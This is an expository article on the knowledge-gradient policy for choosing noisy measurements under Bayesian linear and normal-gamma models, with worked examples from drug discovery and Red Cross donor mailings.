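# The knowledge-gradient policy under a Bayesian linear model

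## Choosing what to measure before a final choice

The knowledge-gradient policy is a rule for deciding what to measure next when an experimenter must choose one option after a limited number of noisy measurements. The experimenter measures the option whose measurement is expected to improve the final choice the most, as if that measurement were the last. The rule comes from Bayesian statistics and operations research. It suits problems where each measurement is slow or expensive, as in drug design, materials science and slow computer simulation.

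In drug discovery, a chemist may start from a base molecule with several open sites and look for the combination of substituents (atoms or small groups of atoms attached at those sites) that kills the most cancer cells. Reyes and Powell (2020), in *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation*, put the number of combinations at 100,000 or more and the budget at 40 or 50 tests. Moisture, contaminants and small shifts in temperature also change the result from one run to the next. After the last test, the chemist still has to choose one compound.

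An experimenter must choose one of M alternatives, each with a fixed but unknown true value. Before choosing, the experimenter makes N measurements, one after another, and each returns the true value of the measured alternative plus random noise. The final choice need not be an alternative that was measured. Statisticians call this the ranking-and-selection problem. Verheijen (1996), in *Combining two classical approaches for statistical selection*, traces it to work that Bechhofer and Gupta began in the 1950s on finding the normal population with the largest mean.

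Since the measurements come in sequence, each result can guide the next measurement. A policy is a function that takes the experimenter's present state of knowledge and returns the next alternative to measure. Classical experimental design mostly fixes the whole list of experiments in advance instead. This makes sense for fitting a linear model because, as Reyes and Powell point out, the accuracy of the fit depends on which experiments one runs and not on their results. But when the goal is to find the best alternative, the results should guide the choice of experiments, because only they can reveal which families of compounds look hopeless, and measuring those families more precisely doesn't help the search.

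### Beliefs, features and the linear model

In the Bayesian approach, the experimenter treats the unknown true values as random and starts with a prior belief, a probability distribution over their possible values. After each measurement, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior belief, which becomes the prior for the next round. An alternative's estimated value is the mean of the current belief about it, and the final choice is the alternative with the highest estimated value after measurement N. Reyes and Powell defend using a prior on practical grounds, arguing that the first experiment has to be run without data but that a chemist already has a good deal of relevant knowledge.

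The simplest belief model treats the alternatives as unrelated. Measuring one alternative then changes only that alternative's estimate, which becomes an average of the old estimate and the new observation, each weighted by its precision (one over its variance). With 100,000 compounds and 50 tests, at least 99,950 estimates would not change. Reyes and Powell remark that this model has not fitted any problem they have worked on.

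Matters improve once the belief includes correlations, and a small numerical case of theirs shows how. Three alternatives have estimated values 20, 16 and 22, with variances 12, 7 and 15. Alternative 3 has covariance 3 with alternative 1 and covariance 4 with alternative 2. The noise variance is 9. The experimenter measures alternative 3 and observes 19, which is 3 below the estimate. Every estimate now moves by

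surprise × (covariance with the measured alternative) / (noise variance + variance of the measured alternative).

The common multiplier is −3/24. The mean of alternative 3 drops by 1.875 to 20.125, that of alternative 1 by 0.375 to 19.625, and that of alternative 2 by 0.5 to 15.5. The variance of alternative 3 falls from 15 to 5.625, and the other two variances shrink a little. Alternative 3 narrowly keeps the lead. If the observation had been below 18, alternative 1 would have become the best candidate without being measured.

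A full table of covariances becomes unwieldy beyond about 1,000 alternatives, and someone has to supply its entries. A linear model avoids both problems. It describes each alternative by a vector x of numerical features and models its true value as x'β, where β is a vector of unknown coefficients shared by all alternatives. In the drug problem, x has a 1 for the base molecule, a 1 for each substituent-site pair present in the compound, and a 0 for each absent pair. A compound's value is then a baseline plus a contribution from each substituent. Chemists call this a quantitative structure-activity relationship (QSAR) model.

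Suppose the molecule has five sites and ten possible substituents at each. That gives 10⁵ = 100,000 compounds, but the linear model has only 51 coefficients, one for the baseline and fifty for the substituents. The model also determines the correlations between compounds. If C is the covariance matrix of the belief about β, then the values of alternatives x and z have covariance x'Cz. Testing one compound gives information about the baseline, which all compounds share, and about five substituent effects, at least one of which appears in 40,950 other compounds. This is why 50 tests can be enough to learn something useful about compounds that are never tested. The chemist seldom knows the noise variance either, and the normal-gamma belief covers it jointly with the coefficients.

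The linear model assumes that a methyl group at one site contributes the same amount whatever sits at the other sites. If substituents interact, more data will not correct the error, and the experimenter may grow steadily more confident in wrong estimates. One could add a coefficient for every pair of substituents at different sites, but in the five-site example that would add 1,000 unknowns, with only 50 tests to estimate them.

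### Two objectives, and a measure of failure

So far only the final choice has counted. Write x_final for the alternative chosen at the end and x₀, x₁, …, x_{N−1} for the alternatives measured along the way. A policy can aim at the expected value of the final choice,

E[x_final'β],

or at the expected sum of the rewards earned during measurement,

E[x₀'β + x₁'β + … + x_{N−1}'β].

The first objective suits laboratory work, where a failed test usually harms nobody. About 30 percent of diabetes patients respond poorly to metformin, the most common drug, and their doctor has roughly two dozen others to try. But each trial is also a treatment, and the patient lives with the result. Reyes and Powell call the laboratory setting offline learning and the doctor's setting online learning. They acknowledge that the distinction is not sharp, since laboratory scientists like to see some successes before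 the end of a campaign.

The two objectives can lead to opposite actions. Measuring a probably mediocre alternative because it is informative sacrifices reward under the summed objective but not under the final-choice objective. The conflict is sharpest at the last measurement. Under the summed objective, no later decision can use what is learned, so the experimenter should take the alternative with the highest estimate. Under the final-choice objective, the last measurement is worth making only if it might change the choice that follows.

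The summed objective is studied as the multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown odds. Reyes and Powell call the slot machines "hopelessly artificial" and date the problem's first computationally tractable solution to the index that Gittins and Jones published in 1974. They also question both objectives, because each is an average over many imagined repetitions, while a real laboratory runs its campaign once and may care more about the chance of clearing some threshold. They say the literature has largely ignored that kind of risk.

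To score a single run, researchers use the opportunity cost: the true value of the best alternative minus the true value of the one finally chosen, or

max over x of x'β, minus x_final'β.

The opportunity cost is zero when the final choice is the best alternative and positive otherwise. If the three alternatives above had true values 21, 15 and 19, choosing alternative 3 would have an opportunity cost of 2. The estimates could all be far off, and the opportunity cost would still be zero as long as the best alternative had the highest estimate. Minimizing expected opportunity cost is equivalent to maximizing the expected value of the final choice, because the true best value does not depend on the policy. Computing opportunity cost requires the true β, so it appears mostly in simulations, where the researcher has set β in advance.

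### Greedy selection, Thompson sampling and random measurement

Researchers usually compare the knowledge-gradient policy with three simple policies. Let θ be the mean of the current belief about β, so that alternative x has estimated value x'θ.

Under the greedy rule, or pure exploitation, the experimenter computes x'θ for every alternative, measures the one with the highest value, updates the belief and repeats. In the three-alternative example, the experimenter measures alternative 3 and then measures it again, because it still has the highest value after the disappointing result.

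Thompson sampling goes back to a 1933 proposal by William R. Thompson. The experimenter draws one vector of coefficients at random from the current belief, measures the alternative that would be best if the draw were true, updates the belief, and draws again. The probability of measuring an alternative therefore equals the probability, under the current belief, that it is the best. If the starting beliefs in the example are normal, alternative 1 beats alternative 3 in about a third of draws, so a Thompson sampler would often measure alternative 1 where a greedy experimenter would not.

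Uniform random measurement, or pure exploration, gives every alternative the same probability 1/M at every step and ignores all results until the final choice.

Reyes and Powell write that the greedy rule "will almost always work poorly", because the experimenter soon gets stuck on an alternative that only seems best. For example, suppose beliefs are independent, alternative 3 is truly worth 21, and alternative 1 is truly worth 25. The greedy experimenter keeps measuring alternative 3, whose estimate settles near 21, while the estimate for alternative 1 stays at 20. This problem is less severe under a linear model, because measuring one alternative also changes the estimates of the others, so their verdict should not be applied to that case without a test. They expect random measurement to do badly with a separate estimate for each alternative and reasonably well with a parametric model.

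Unlike these policies, the knowledge-gradient policy accounts for how a measurement might change the final choice. It ranks the alternatives by the knowledge-gradient factor, which is the expected increase in the highest estimated value from measuring an alternative once.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of valuing a measurement by how much it improves a decision is much older than the name "knowledge gradient". In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), Raiffa and Schlaifer treated opportunity loss, the value of information and the selection of the best of several processes within one theory. In this tradition, the value of a sample is the expected payoff of the best decision after seeing it minus the expected payoff of the best decision without it. Garnett, in *Bayesian Optimization* (2023), credits Raiffa, Schlaifer and Dennis Lindley with promoting the general approach of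 choosing a utility function that reflects the goal, choosing a model of the outcomes, and designing each experiment to maximize expected utility.

In principle the recipe yields an optimal policy for all N measurements, but almost nobody can compute it in practice. With 100,000 compounds and 50 tests, there are 10²⁵⁰ sequences of measurements, even before counting the results each might return. Harold Kushner ran into this difficulty in the early 1960s and called the optimal policy "virtually impossible to compute". Garnett dates Bayesian optimization (the search for the maximum of an expensive function using a probability model) from Kushner's papers of that period. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (2018) names Kushner, Žilinskas and Močkus as the founders of the field.

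In 1972, Močkus proposed treating the next measurement as the last one and choosing it to maximize the expected value of the decision right after it. Frazier, Powell and Dayanik acknowledge this earlier work in a retrospective in INFORMS Journal on Computing's *Note from the Editor*, and point out that Močkus restricted the final choice to points already measured. Gupta and Miescke, in *Bayesian look ahead one-stage sampling allocations for selection of the best population* (1996), applied the same one-step reasoning to ranking and selection, for independent normal populations with a common known variance.

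The name "knowledge gradient" dates from a 2008 paper by Frazier, Powell and Dayanik, which still assumed independent beliefs. Their 2009 paper extended the policy to correlated normal beliefs. Powell, in *The Knowledge Gradient*, suggests that this was the first policy to explicitly account for correlations between alternatives. That may well be true within the bandit literature, but it is too broad as a general claim, since Kushner's model of the 1960s was a Gaussian process, in which the values at different points are correlated by construction. The retrospective in INFORMS Journal on Computing makes a narrower and better-supported claim, that earlier versions of the policy either assumed independent beliefs or restricted the final choice to measured points, and that the 2009 paper removed both limits. The three also recall that they adopted one-step reasoning as an approximation to the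 full problem and were surprised at how well it worked.

Negoescu, Frazier and Powell first used the policy with a linear model in a 2011 paper on drug discovery. Powell traces that paper to Diana Negoescu's undergraduate thesis.

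## The expected gain from one more measurement

If the experimenter stopped measuring now, the final choice would be the alternative with the highest estimated value. Write m_x for the estimated value of alternative x under the present belief S (in the linear model, m_x = x'θ). The value of the belief is then

V(S) = max over x of m_x.

The highest current estimate is the expected true value of the final choice if the experimenter stops now, because each estimate is the mean of the belief about an alternative. It is usually lower than the expected true value of the best alternative, since the experimenter doesn't know which one is best. The difference is the expected opportunity cost of stopping now.

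One more measurement would change the belief, and V with it. The experimenter can't know the result in advance but can average over the results that the present belief predicts. The knowledge-gradient factor of alternative x is

KG(x) = E[max over z of m_z after measuring x] − max over z of m_z now.

Here z runs over all the alternatives, because measuring x may change the estimates of other alternatives, and any alternative may be the final choice. Under the knowledge-gradient policy, the experimenter computes KG(x) for every x and measures the alternative with the largest KG(x).

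Suppose A is known to be worth 10 and B has an estimate of 9. Measuring B will move its estimate to 6 or 12 with equal probability. The experimenter will then choose A and expect 10 if the estimate falls, or choose B and expect 12 if it rises. The average is 11, compared with 10 without the measurement, so the factor of B is 1, even though the estimate of B is still 9 on average. The factor of A is zero because its value is already known.

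One can also estimate the factor by simulation, which is how Reyes and Powell introduce it to laboratory scientists. The scientist draws an imaginary result for experiment x, updates the belief, and records the highest estimate. After 100 draws, the scientist averages the recorded values and subtracts the present highest estimate. The answer is in the same units as the alternatives' values, so the scientist can compare it with the price of the experiment.

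### Why the factor is never negative

Averaged over the possible results, the new estimate of each alternative equals its present estimate. The maximum is a convex function, and Jensen's inequality says that the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average. Therefore

E[max over z of m_z after] ≥ max over z of E[m_z after] = max over z of m_z now.

The same conclusion follows without the inequality. The experimenter could ignore the result and keep the alternative with the highest current estimate. On average, that alternative's new estimate equals its current one, so having the option to switch after the measurement cannot lower the expected value of the final choice.

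This holds only on average, and only under the experimenter's own belief. A single result can lower V. In the earlier three-alternative example, the observation of 19 lowered the highest estimate from 22 to 20.125. If the prior is badly wrong, a measurement can lead to a worse final choice.

The factor is exactly zero when the same alternative would lead after every possible result. Suppose treatment A is known to succeed 70 percent of the time, while the belief about treatment B is a Beta(6, 6) distribution, with a mean of 50 percent. One trial of B would move its estimate to 54 percent after a success or 46 percent after a failure. The doctor would choose A either way, so the trial has no value for the choice, although it teaches the doctor something about B. Nine successes in a row would raise the estimate of B to 71 percent and change the choice, but the factor doesn't include that possibility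 because it covers only one trial.

### One step of a longer problem

With N measurements to make, the ideal policy solves a dynamic program, a calculation that works backward from the last decision. After the last measurement, the value of a belief is the highest estimate:

V_N(S) = max over x of m_x.

At each earlier stage n, the value is what the experimenter can expect by measuring the best alternative now and continuing optimally afterward:

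V_n(S) = max over x of E[V_{n+1}(S') | S, x],

where S' is the belief after the next result. Even a small problem outgrows this calculation. Reyes and Powell consider 100 possible experiments with 10 possible outcomes each. Looking five experiments ahead gives 10¹⁵ paths, while looking one ahead gives only 1,000. Frazier and Wang (2015), in *Bayesian optimization for materials design*, describe the full problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, meaning a sequence of decisions in which the quantities that matter stay hidden. They report that researchers have computed optimal strategies for small ranking-and-selection problems, but that the general problem is out of reach.

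The knowledge-gradient policy replaces V_{n+1} with V_N at every stage. With 40 measurements left, the experimenter chooses the next one as if it were the last, updates the belief, and does the same with 39 left. The replacement is exact at the last stage, where V_{n+1} is already V_N. Frazier, Powell and Dayanik note in the *Online Supplement to "The Knowledge-Gradient Policy for Correlated Normal Beliefs"* that the policy is therefore optimal by construction when N = 1, and they prove that its shortfall vanishes as N goes to infinity.

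For intermediate N, it helps to write the expected value of the final choice as a sum. Each measurement changes V by some amount, and the expected change is the factor of the alternative measured. So under any policy,

E[value of the final choice] = V(S₀) + E[KG₀(x₀) + KG₁(x₁) + … + KG_{N−1}(x_{N−1})],

where S₀ is the prior belief and KG_n is the factor computed after n measurements. An optimal policy maximizes the whole sum. The knowledge-gradient policy takes the largest available term at each step, much as a climber might always take the steepest path uphill, which is a reasonable way to understand the word "gradient". It can go wrong when a measurement with a small factor now would make later factors much larger.

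### Independent normal beliefs

The factor has a short formula when beliefs about the alternatives are independent and normal and the noise variance λ is known. Measuring x then changes only m_x. If v_x is the variance of the belief about x, the new estimate will be

m_x + σ̃_x Z, with σ̃_x = v_x / √(v_x + λ).

Z is the standardized surprise, or the observation minus its expected value, divided by its standard deviation. Before the measurement, Z has a standard normal distribution. The slope σ̃_x is how far the estimate moves per unit of Z. Its square is how much the measurement reduces the variance of the belief about x.

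Let c be the highest estimate among the other alternatives. If x is behind, measuring it pays off only when the new estimate rises above c, and the gain is the excess. If x is ahead, measuring it pays off only when the new estimate falls below c, because the experimenter can then switch to the rival. The normal distribution is symmetric, so one formula covers both cases:

KG(x) = σ̃_x f(−|m_x − c| / σ̃_x), where f(z) = φ(z) + zΦ(z).

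Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. The function f(z) is the average of max(z + Z, 0) for a standard normal Z, which equals the integral of (z + t)φ(t) over all t above −z. The z term integrates to zΦ(z) and the t term to φ(z).

The function falls quickly as the gap widens: f(0) is 0.399, f(−1) is 0.083, f(−2) is 0.0085 and f(−3) is 0.0004. So if two alternatives have the same slope, one whose gap to its best rival is three times that slope has a factor about a thousand times smaller than one tied with its best rival.

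For the three alternatives from before, with the covariances set to zero and a noise variance of 9, the formula gives:

| Alternative | Estimate | Variance | Slope | Knowledge-gradient factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 12 | 2.62 | 0.335 |
| 2 | 16 | 7 | 1.75 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 22 | 15 | 3.06 | 0.473 |

The experimenter measures alternative 3. It already leads, but its estimate has a 26 percent chance of falling below 20, and in those cases switching to alternative 1 gains 1.84 on average. An exact formula is useful even in this small case, because with 100 simulated results the standard error of alternative 3's factor would be about 0.24, half the factor itself.

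Now suppose the observation is again 19. The estimate of alternative 3 drops to 20.125 and its variance to 5.625. Its factor rises slightly, to 0.53, because the top estimates are now close. But the factor of alternative 1 jumps from 0.335 to 0.98, although nobody has measured it. The experimenter therefore measures alternative 1 next, whereas the greedy rule would measure alternative 3 again.

A steeper slope can offset a lower estimate. When the best rival's estimate is 22, an alternative with an estimate of 22 and a slope of 1 has a factor of about 0.40, as does one with an estimate of 21.0 and a slope of 2, 19.8 and 3, or 18.4 and 4. Uncertainty about an alternative raises its factor only if the measurement can reduce that uncertainty. If the noise variance in the example were 100 instead of 9, the initial factor of alternative 1 would fall from 0.335 to 0.018, even though its own variance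 would still be 12.

Reyes and Powell illustrate the trade-off with sets of five alternatives. The factor increases with uncertainty when the estimates are equal, and with the estimate when the uncertainties are equal. They summarize the lesson for scientists as "uncertainty is good (but within reason)". With equal variances, however, a high estimate matters only because it puts an alternative in contention, so the factor does not always increase with the estimate. The top two alternatives always tie, because each is compared with the other and the gap is the same in both directions. If the leader is far ahead of everything else, its factor is tiny, since no plausible result would change the choice.

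### Designs that reduce uncertainty about everything

An experimenter could instead choose the measurements that most reduce uncertainty about the coefficients. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014) traces the general form of Bayesian experimental design to Lindley (1956) and lists several ways to measure the remaining uncertainty. An A-optimal design minimizes the trace of the posterior covariance matrix, which is the sum of the coefficients' posterior variances. A D-optimal design minimizes the matrix's determinant, and an E-optimal design minimizes its largest eigenvalue. *Goal-Oriented Optimal Design of Experiments for Large-Scale Bayesian Linear Inverse Problems* (2018) uses A- and D-optimality as standard criteria for linear problems with a normal posterior.

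Another approach is to maximize expected information gain, which *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026) defines as the expected drop in Shannon entropy from the prior to the posterior. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. The same quantity is also the entropy of the predicted observation minus the entropy it would have if the coefficients were known, and this second form makes the linear case easy. Let C be the covariance matrix of the belief about β and λ the known noise variance. The observation of x has variance x'Cx + λ before the measurement, and would have variance λ if β were known. The entropy of a normal distribution is half the logarithm of its variance plus a constant, so the information gain is

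½ log(1 + x'Cx / λ).

Maximizing this means measuring the alternative whose value is most uncertain. For a single measurement under a normal belief, the D-optimal choice is the same. The A-optimal choice instead maximizes the reduction in the trace, which is

‖Cx‖² / (λ + x'Cx).

Neither expression contains the estimate θ, so an experimenter following either rule could list all the measurements before seeing any results, as in classical design.

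In the three-alternative example with independent beliefs, both rules at first make the same choices as the knowledge-gradient policy, measuring alternative 3 and then alternative 1. Suppose alternative 1 returns exactly 20. The estimates are now 20, 16 and 20.125, with variances 5.14, 7 and 5.63. Both rules now select alternative 2, which has the largest variance. Its knowledge-gradient factor is 0.005, compared with 0.49 for alternative 1 and 0.53 for alternative 3. By measuring alternative 2, the experimenter would learn more about the set as a whole but would almost certainly make the same final choice.

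A-optimal design suits a chemist who wants to know what every substituent does, perhaps for use in later projects, and so has good reason to measure poor compounds. The right criterion depends on what the chemist will do with the knowledge. *Generalizing Bayesian Optimization with Decision-theoretic Entropies* (2022) makes this precise by defining a general entropy as the smallest expected loss that a decision-maker can achieve under the present belief. If the decision is to choose an alternative, and the loss is minus its true value, the expected drop in this entropy is exactly the knowledge-gradient factor. Shannon entropy is another case, in which the decision is to report a probability distribution and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability (or density) it gave to the truth.

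### Expected improvement

The closest relative of the knowledge-gradient factor is expected improvement, which engineers widely use to optimize slow computer simulations. In its original form it assumes measurements without noise. Let y* be the best value observed so far. If the belief about an unmeasured point x is normal with mean m_x and standard deviation σ_x, then

EI(x) = E[max(value of x − y*, 0)] = σ_x f((m_x − y*) / σ_x),

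with the same function f as before. Frazier and Wang derive this rule as the optimal policy under three assumptions: the experimenter will take one more sample, samples have no noise, and the final choice must be a point already sampled. The knowledge-gradient policy keeps the assumption of one more sample and drops the other two.

Frazier and Wang also show that the factor equals expected improvement when measurements have no noise, the present choice is limited to the points measured so far, and the next choice is limited to those points plus the new one. *Experimental Design via Generalized Mean Objective Cost of Uncertainty* (2018) gives the same reduction for Efficient Global Optimization (EGO), the algorithm with which Jones, Schonlau and Welch popularized expected improvement in the 1990s.

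Noise causes trouble for expected improvement because y* is no longer known. The highest noisy observation is a poor substitute because it is usually too high. If ten alternatives all have a true value of 0 and the noise has a standard deviation of 3, the highest of ten single observations will be about 4.6 on average, so the next candidate would be compared with roughly 4.6 when the best true value is 0. Noise can also make repeating a measurement useful. Expected improvement is zero at a point already measured, which is correct when a repeat would return the same number. The knowledge-gradient factor there is generally positive, because a second noisy measurement can still change which alternative is chosen.

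Expected improvement also credits a measurement only with what it might reveal about the measured point. Suppose a factory makes a profit of 10 with its present process. With one unit of an additive the profit would be 9 + u, where u is unknown with mean 0 and variance 4. With three units it would be −20 + 3u, because the additive is expensive. The noise variance is 4. Nobody would adopt the three-unit process, and its expected improvement over 10 is less than one millionth. But three units make the effect of the additive easier to see through the noise. A trial of the three-unit process moves the estimate for the one-unit process with a slope of 1.90, while a trial of the one-unit process itself moves it with a slope of only 1.41. The knowledge-gradient factors are 0.36 and 0.20, so the policy selects the hopeless process for its information. (Only the one-unit process has a realistic chance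 of overtaking the present one, so the independent-normal formula still gives the right numbers here. In general, when estimates move together, many alternatives may overtake one another and the calculation takes more work.)

The example also shows how the policy depends on the model. Reyes and Powell warn that with a parametric model, choosing experiments to improve the final choice often leads to extreme experiments. Simple models, such as linear ones, tend to fit best near the optimum and less well at the extremes, where, for instance, high temperatures may start reactions that the model leaves out. If three units of the additive have an effect that one unit does not, the trial that is informative under the model could lead the factory to the wrong decision.

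### The 2009 experiments

In their 2009 paper, Frazier, Powell and Dayanik compared the knowledge-gradient policy with two methods built on expected improvement. The one for noisy measurements was sequential kriging optimization (SKO), which Huang and colleagues published in 2006. SKO replaces y* with the estimate at a measured point that still looks good after a penalty for uncertainty. It then multiplies the expected improvement by a factor that approaches zero where the remaining uncertainty is small compared with the noise. These changes are sensible, but they are not derived from how a noisy result would change the final choice.

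Frazier and Wang report that the knowledge-gradient policy needed fewer measurements than SKO to find points with high values on noisy problems, and fewer than expected improvement on noise-free problems. Frazier helped devise the policy, and its developers ran these tests themselves.

The noise-free comparison gives a better idea of where the saving comes from. Without noise, the policy has only two advantages over expected improvement. It can choose an unmeasured point at the end, and it values a measurement partly for what it reveals about other points. The saving on those problems presumably comes from one or both of these. On noisy problems, the policy and SKO also treat noise differently, so comparing them can't separate the effects.

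The derivation does not guarantee that the knowledge-gradient policy will outperform other policies on every problem. The knowledge-gradient factor is an average over all the functions that the experimenter's belief allows, weighted by their probability. Even a policy with the best possible average under that belief can do worse than another policy on a particular function.

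## The linear model with unknown noise and its Student-t prediction

Computing a knowledge-gradient factor requires a probability distribution for the next result. The formula for independent normal beliefs uses a known noise variance λ, but λ is unknown in many applications, such as raising money by mail.

The American Red Cross gains many new donors after a major disaster, but only 30 percent of them give a second time, according to *Efficient Learning of Donor Retention Strategies for the American Red Cross* (Han, Ryzhov and Defourny, 2013). To win them back, the charity mails appeals that vary in many features: the story in the letter, a small card affirming that the reader is a Red Cross supporter, gifts such as address labels, and the group of donors who receive the letter. A campaign's result is its success rate, the share of letters that bring a donation. The number of possible designs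 grows exponentially with the number of features, but a charity that tests one design a month can test only 20 in 20 months. After the tests, the charity chooses a design for the large-scale campaign.

A success rate p lies between 0 and 1, but a linear model can predict any number. Han (2015), in *Statistical and Optimal Learning with Applications in Business Analytics*, therefore applies the linear model to the logit of the success rate,

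y = log(p / (1 − p)).

Success rates of 5.2 and 6.9 percent have logits of −2.9 and −2.6. The logit rises with p, so the best design is the same on either scale. But the knowledge-gradient factor is then a gain in logits, so the charity has to convert it before comparing it with the cost of a mailing.

Part of the noise comes from chance in who replies. At a success rate of 5.4 percent, this gives the logit a standard deviation of about 0.14 for 1,000 letters and 0.04 for 10,000. The season and the news also affect donations, but there is no formula for the size of their effects. The charity could estimate the total variance from old campaigns and treat the estimate as exact, but Han and colleagues warn that an inaccurate estimate may bias the evaluation of new information.

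### Updating the coefficients when the noise is known

Suppose for now that λ is known and that the belief about the coefficients β is normal with mean θ and covariance matrix C. The experimenter measures alternative x and observes y. The surprise is y − x'θ, and Bayes' rule gives

θ' = θ + Cx(y − x'θ) / (λ + x'Cx),

C' = C − Cxx'C / (λ + x'Cx).

A prime on a parameter marks its value after the measurement, while a prime on a vector, as in x'θ, means transpose. The first line applies the update for correlated beliefs from the three-alternative example to coefficients instead of alternatives. Cx holds the covariances between the coefficients and the value of x. The second line does not contain y.

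These formulas come from adding precisions. An observation of x adds xx'/λ to the inverse of C, and the matrix inversion lemma turns that sum into the second line without inverting a matrix. With r coefficients, computation and storage grow as r². In the drug problem, C has 2,601 entries, compared with ten billion for a full covariance table.

The rest of this section uses an invented example. The Red Cross can add a supporter card to a plain letter, replace the usual story with one about disaster preparedness, or do both. The coefficients are a baseline, a card effect and a story effect, with mean θ = (−2.9, 0.1, 0.2). Each has variance 0.09 with no covariances, and λ is also 0.09. The charity tries both changes, so x = (1, 1, 1) and it expects a logit of −2.6. The success rate is 3.9 percent, which is a logit of −3.2. This is 0.6 lower than expected, and the mean of each coefficient falls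 by 0.09/0.36, or a quarter, of that difference. The new mean is (−3.05, −0.05, 0.05).

The card's estimated effect has changed from positive to slightly negative, although the charity has never tested the card alone. One campaign gives information only about the sum of the three coefficients, so the update divides the prediction error among them according to their prior variances. The update also creates a covariance of −0.0225 between each pair of coefficients, so if the baseline is higher than its new estimate, one or both of the other effects are probably lower than theirs.

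### A joint belief about the coefficients and the noise

Researchers had already dealt with unknown noise for alternatives without shared coefficients. *New Developments in Ranking and Selection* (Branke, Chick and Schmidt, 2005) compared selection procedures for independent normal measurements with unknown variances. *Sequential sampling to myopically maximize the expected value of information* (Chick, Branke and Schmidt, 2010) then worked out one-step sampling for that setting with fewer approximations than earlier methods. The 2011 drug-discovery version of the policy uses regression but assumes a known variance. *Optimal Learning* (Powell and Ryzhov, 2018) reports that this version made it possible to search 87,000 drug combinations with a few hundred experiments.

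In 2013, Han and colleagues combined the two lines of work in what they describe as the first procedure of this kind to learn the regression coefficients and the noise at the same time. They published the full treatment as *Optimal Learning in Linear Regression with Combinatorial Feature Selection* (2016).

The normal-gamma belief describes the coefficients and the noise precision ρ = 1/λ with four parameters (θ, Σ, a, b). The precision has a Gamma(a, b) distribution, whose density is proportional to ρ^(a−1) e^(−bρ). Its mean is a/b and its standard deviation is √a/b, so for a given mean, a larger a means a firmer belief about the noise. Given ρ, the coefficients are normal with mean θ and covariance Σ/ρ.

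The matrix Σ thus expresses uncertainty about the coefficients in multiples of the noise variance. In the Red Cross case the coefficient variances equal the noise variance, so Σ is the identity matrix. Substituting C = λΣ into the update for θ makes λ cancel:

θ' = θ + Σx(y − x'θ) / (1 + x'Σx).

The experimenter can therefore update the estimates without knowing the noise variance, as long as the ratio in Σ is correct. The same substitution removes λ from the covariance matrix update.

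### Deriving the four updates

By Bayes' rule, the belief after observing y is proportional to the old belief times the probability density of y. Up to constants, the old belief is

ρ^(r/2) exp[−(ρ/2)(β − θ)'Σ⁻¹(β − θ)] × ρ^(a−1) exp(−bρ),

and the density of y is

ρ^(1/2) exp[−(ρ/2)(y − x'β)²].

Both contain a quadratic expression in β multiplied by −ρ/2. Completing the square combines the two quadratics into one, plus a remainder:

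(β − θ)'Σ⁻¹(β − θ) + (y − x'β)² = (β − θ')'(Σ')⁻¹(β − θ') + (y − x'θ)² / (1 + x'Σx).

The first term on the right has the form of a normal belief with mean θ' and relative covariance Σ'. The remainder does not contain β, but it is still multiplied by −ρ/2, so it joins −bρ in the exponent and increases b. The extra factor ρ^(1/2) increases a by one half. The product is again a normal-gamma belief, with

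θ' = θ + Σx(y − x'θ) / (1 + x'Σx)

Σ' = Σ − Σxx'Σ / (1 + x'Σx)

a' = a + 1/2

b' = b + (y − x'θ)² / (2(1 + x'Σx)).

Since the form of the belief never changes, the experimenter can repeat these four lines after every measurement. (The proofs in the thesis and in the journal paper's appendix introduce the observation with variance x'Σx/ρ. That is a slip, and the density on the next line uses the correct variance, 1/ρ.)

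In the Red Cross case, let a = 2 and b = 0.18, so b/a is 0.09, as before. The bad result changes θ exactly as it did when the noise was known. The diagonal of Σ falls from 1 to 0.75, a rises to 2.5, and b rises to 0.18 + 0.36/8 = 0.225.

### The distribution of the next result

Before the campaign, the charity is uncertain about y for three reasons: it doesn't know the coefficients, it doesn't know the noise precision, and the noise itself is random. Integrating out the coefficients is easy because everything is normal once ρ is fixed. The true value x'β then has mean x'θ and variance x'Σx/ρ, and the noise adds an independent variance of 1/ρ. So, given ρ,

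y is normal with mean x'θ and variance (1 + x'Σx)/ρ.

To integrate out ρ, write u = y − x'θ for the surprise and k = 1 + x'Σx. The density of u is proportional to

∫ ρ^(1/2) exp(−ρu²/(2k)) × ρ^(a−1) exp(−bρ) dρ,

with the integral running from zero to infinity. The integrand has the form of a Gamma density with its constant missing, and the integral is proportional to

(b + u²/(2k))^(−(a+1/2)).

Now measure the surprise in units of √(bk/a) by setting u = √(bk/a) · t. The density of t is proportional to

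(1 + t²/(2a))^(−(2a+1)/2),

which is the standard Student-t density with s = 2a degrees of freedom. The predictive distribution is therefore

y = x'θ + √(b(1 + x'Σx)/a) · T,

where T is a standard Student-t variable with 2a degrees of freedom.

One can picture drawing the noise precision first and then the observation. When the precision is low, the observation can fall very far from its mean, and mixing these cases with the ordinary ones gives the distribution heavier tails than a normal distribution. Han compares this to classical statistics, where a Student-t distribution also replaces the normal when the variance has to be estimated.

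Han and colleagues give b(1 + x'Σx)/a as the scale parameter in the main text, but many statistical packages define the scale as the square root of this quantity, so anyone who programs the formula should check the software's definition.

For the combined design in the Red Cross case, the square root is √(0.09 × 4) = 0.6. The charity therefore predicts a logit of −2.6 + 0.6T, where T has a Student-t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom. The observed logit of −3.2 corresponds to T = −1.

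### One random number moves every estimate

Before the measurement, θ, Σ, a, b and x are all fixed, and only y is uncertain. Substituting the predictive formula into the update for θ gives

θ' = θ + Σx · √(b / (a(1 + x'Σx))) · T.

For any alternative w, measured or not, the new estimated value is therefore

w'θ' = w'θ + T · w'Σx · √(b / (a(1 + x'Σx))).

The multiplier of T is the slope of w when the experimenter measures x. It corresponds to σ̃ for independent normal beliefs, and T replaces Z as the standardized surprise. With 100,000 alternatives there are 100,000 slopes but only one random number, so the knowledge-gradient factor reduces to a one-dimensional calculation.

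The table shows the four Red Cross designs when the charity tests the combined one.

| Design | Estimated logit | Success rate | Slope | Estimated logit if T = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain letter | −2.90 | 5.2% | 0.15 | −3.05 |
| Card only | −2.80 | 5.7% | 0.30 | −3.10 |
| Story only | −2.70 | 6.3% | 0.30 | −3.00 |
| Card and story | −2.60 | 6.9% | 0.45 | −3.05 |

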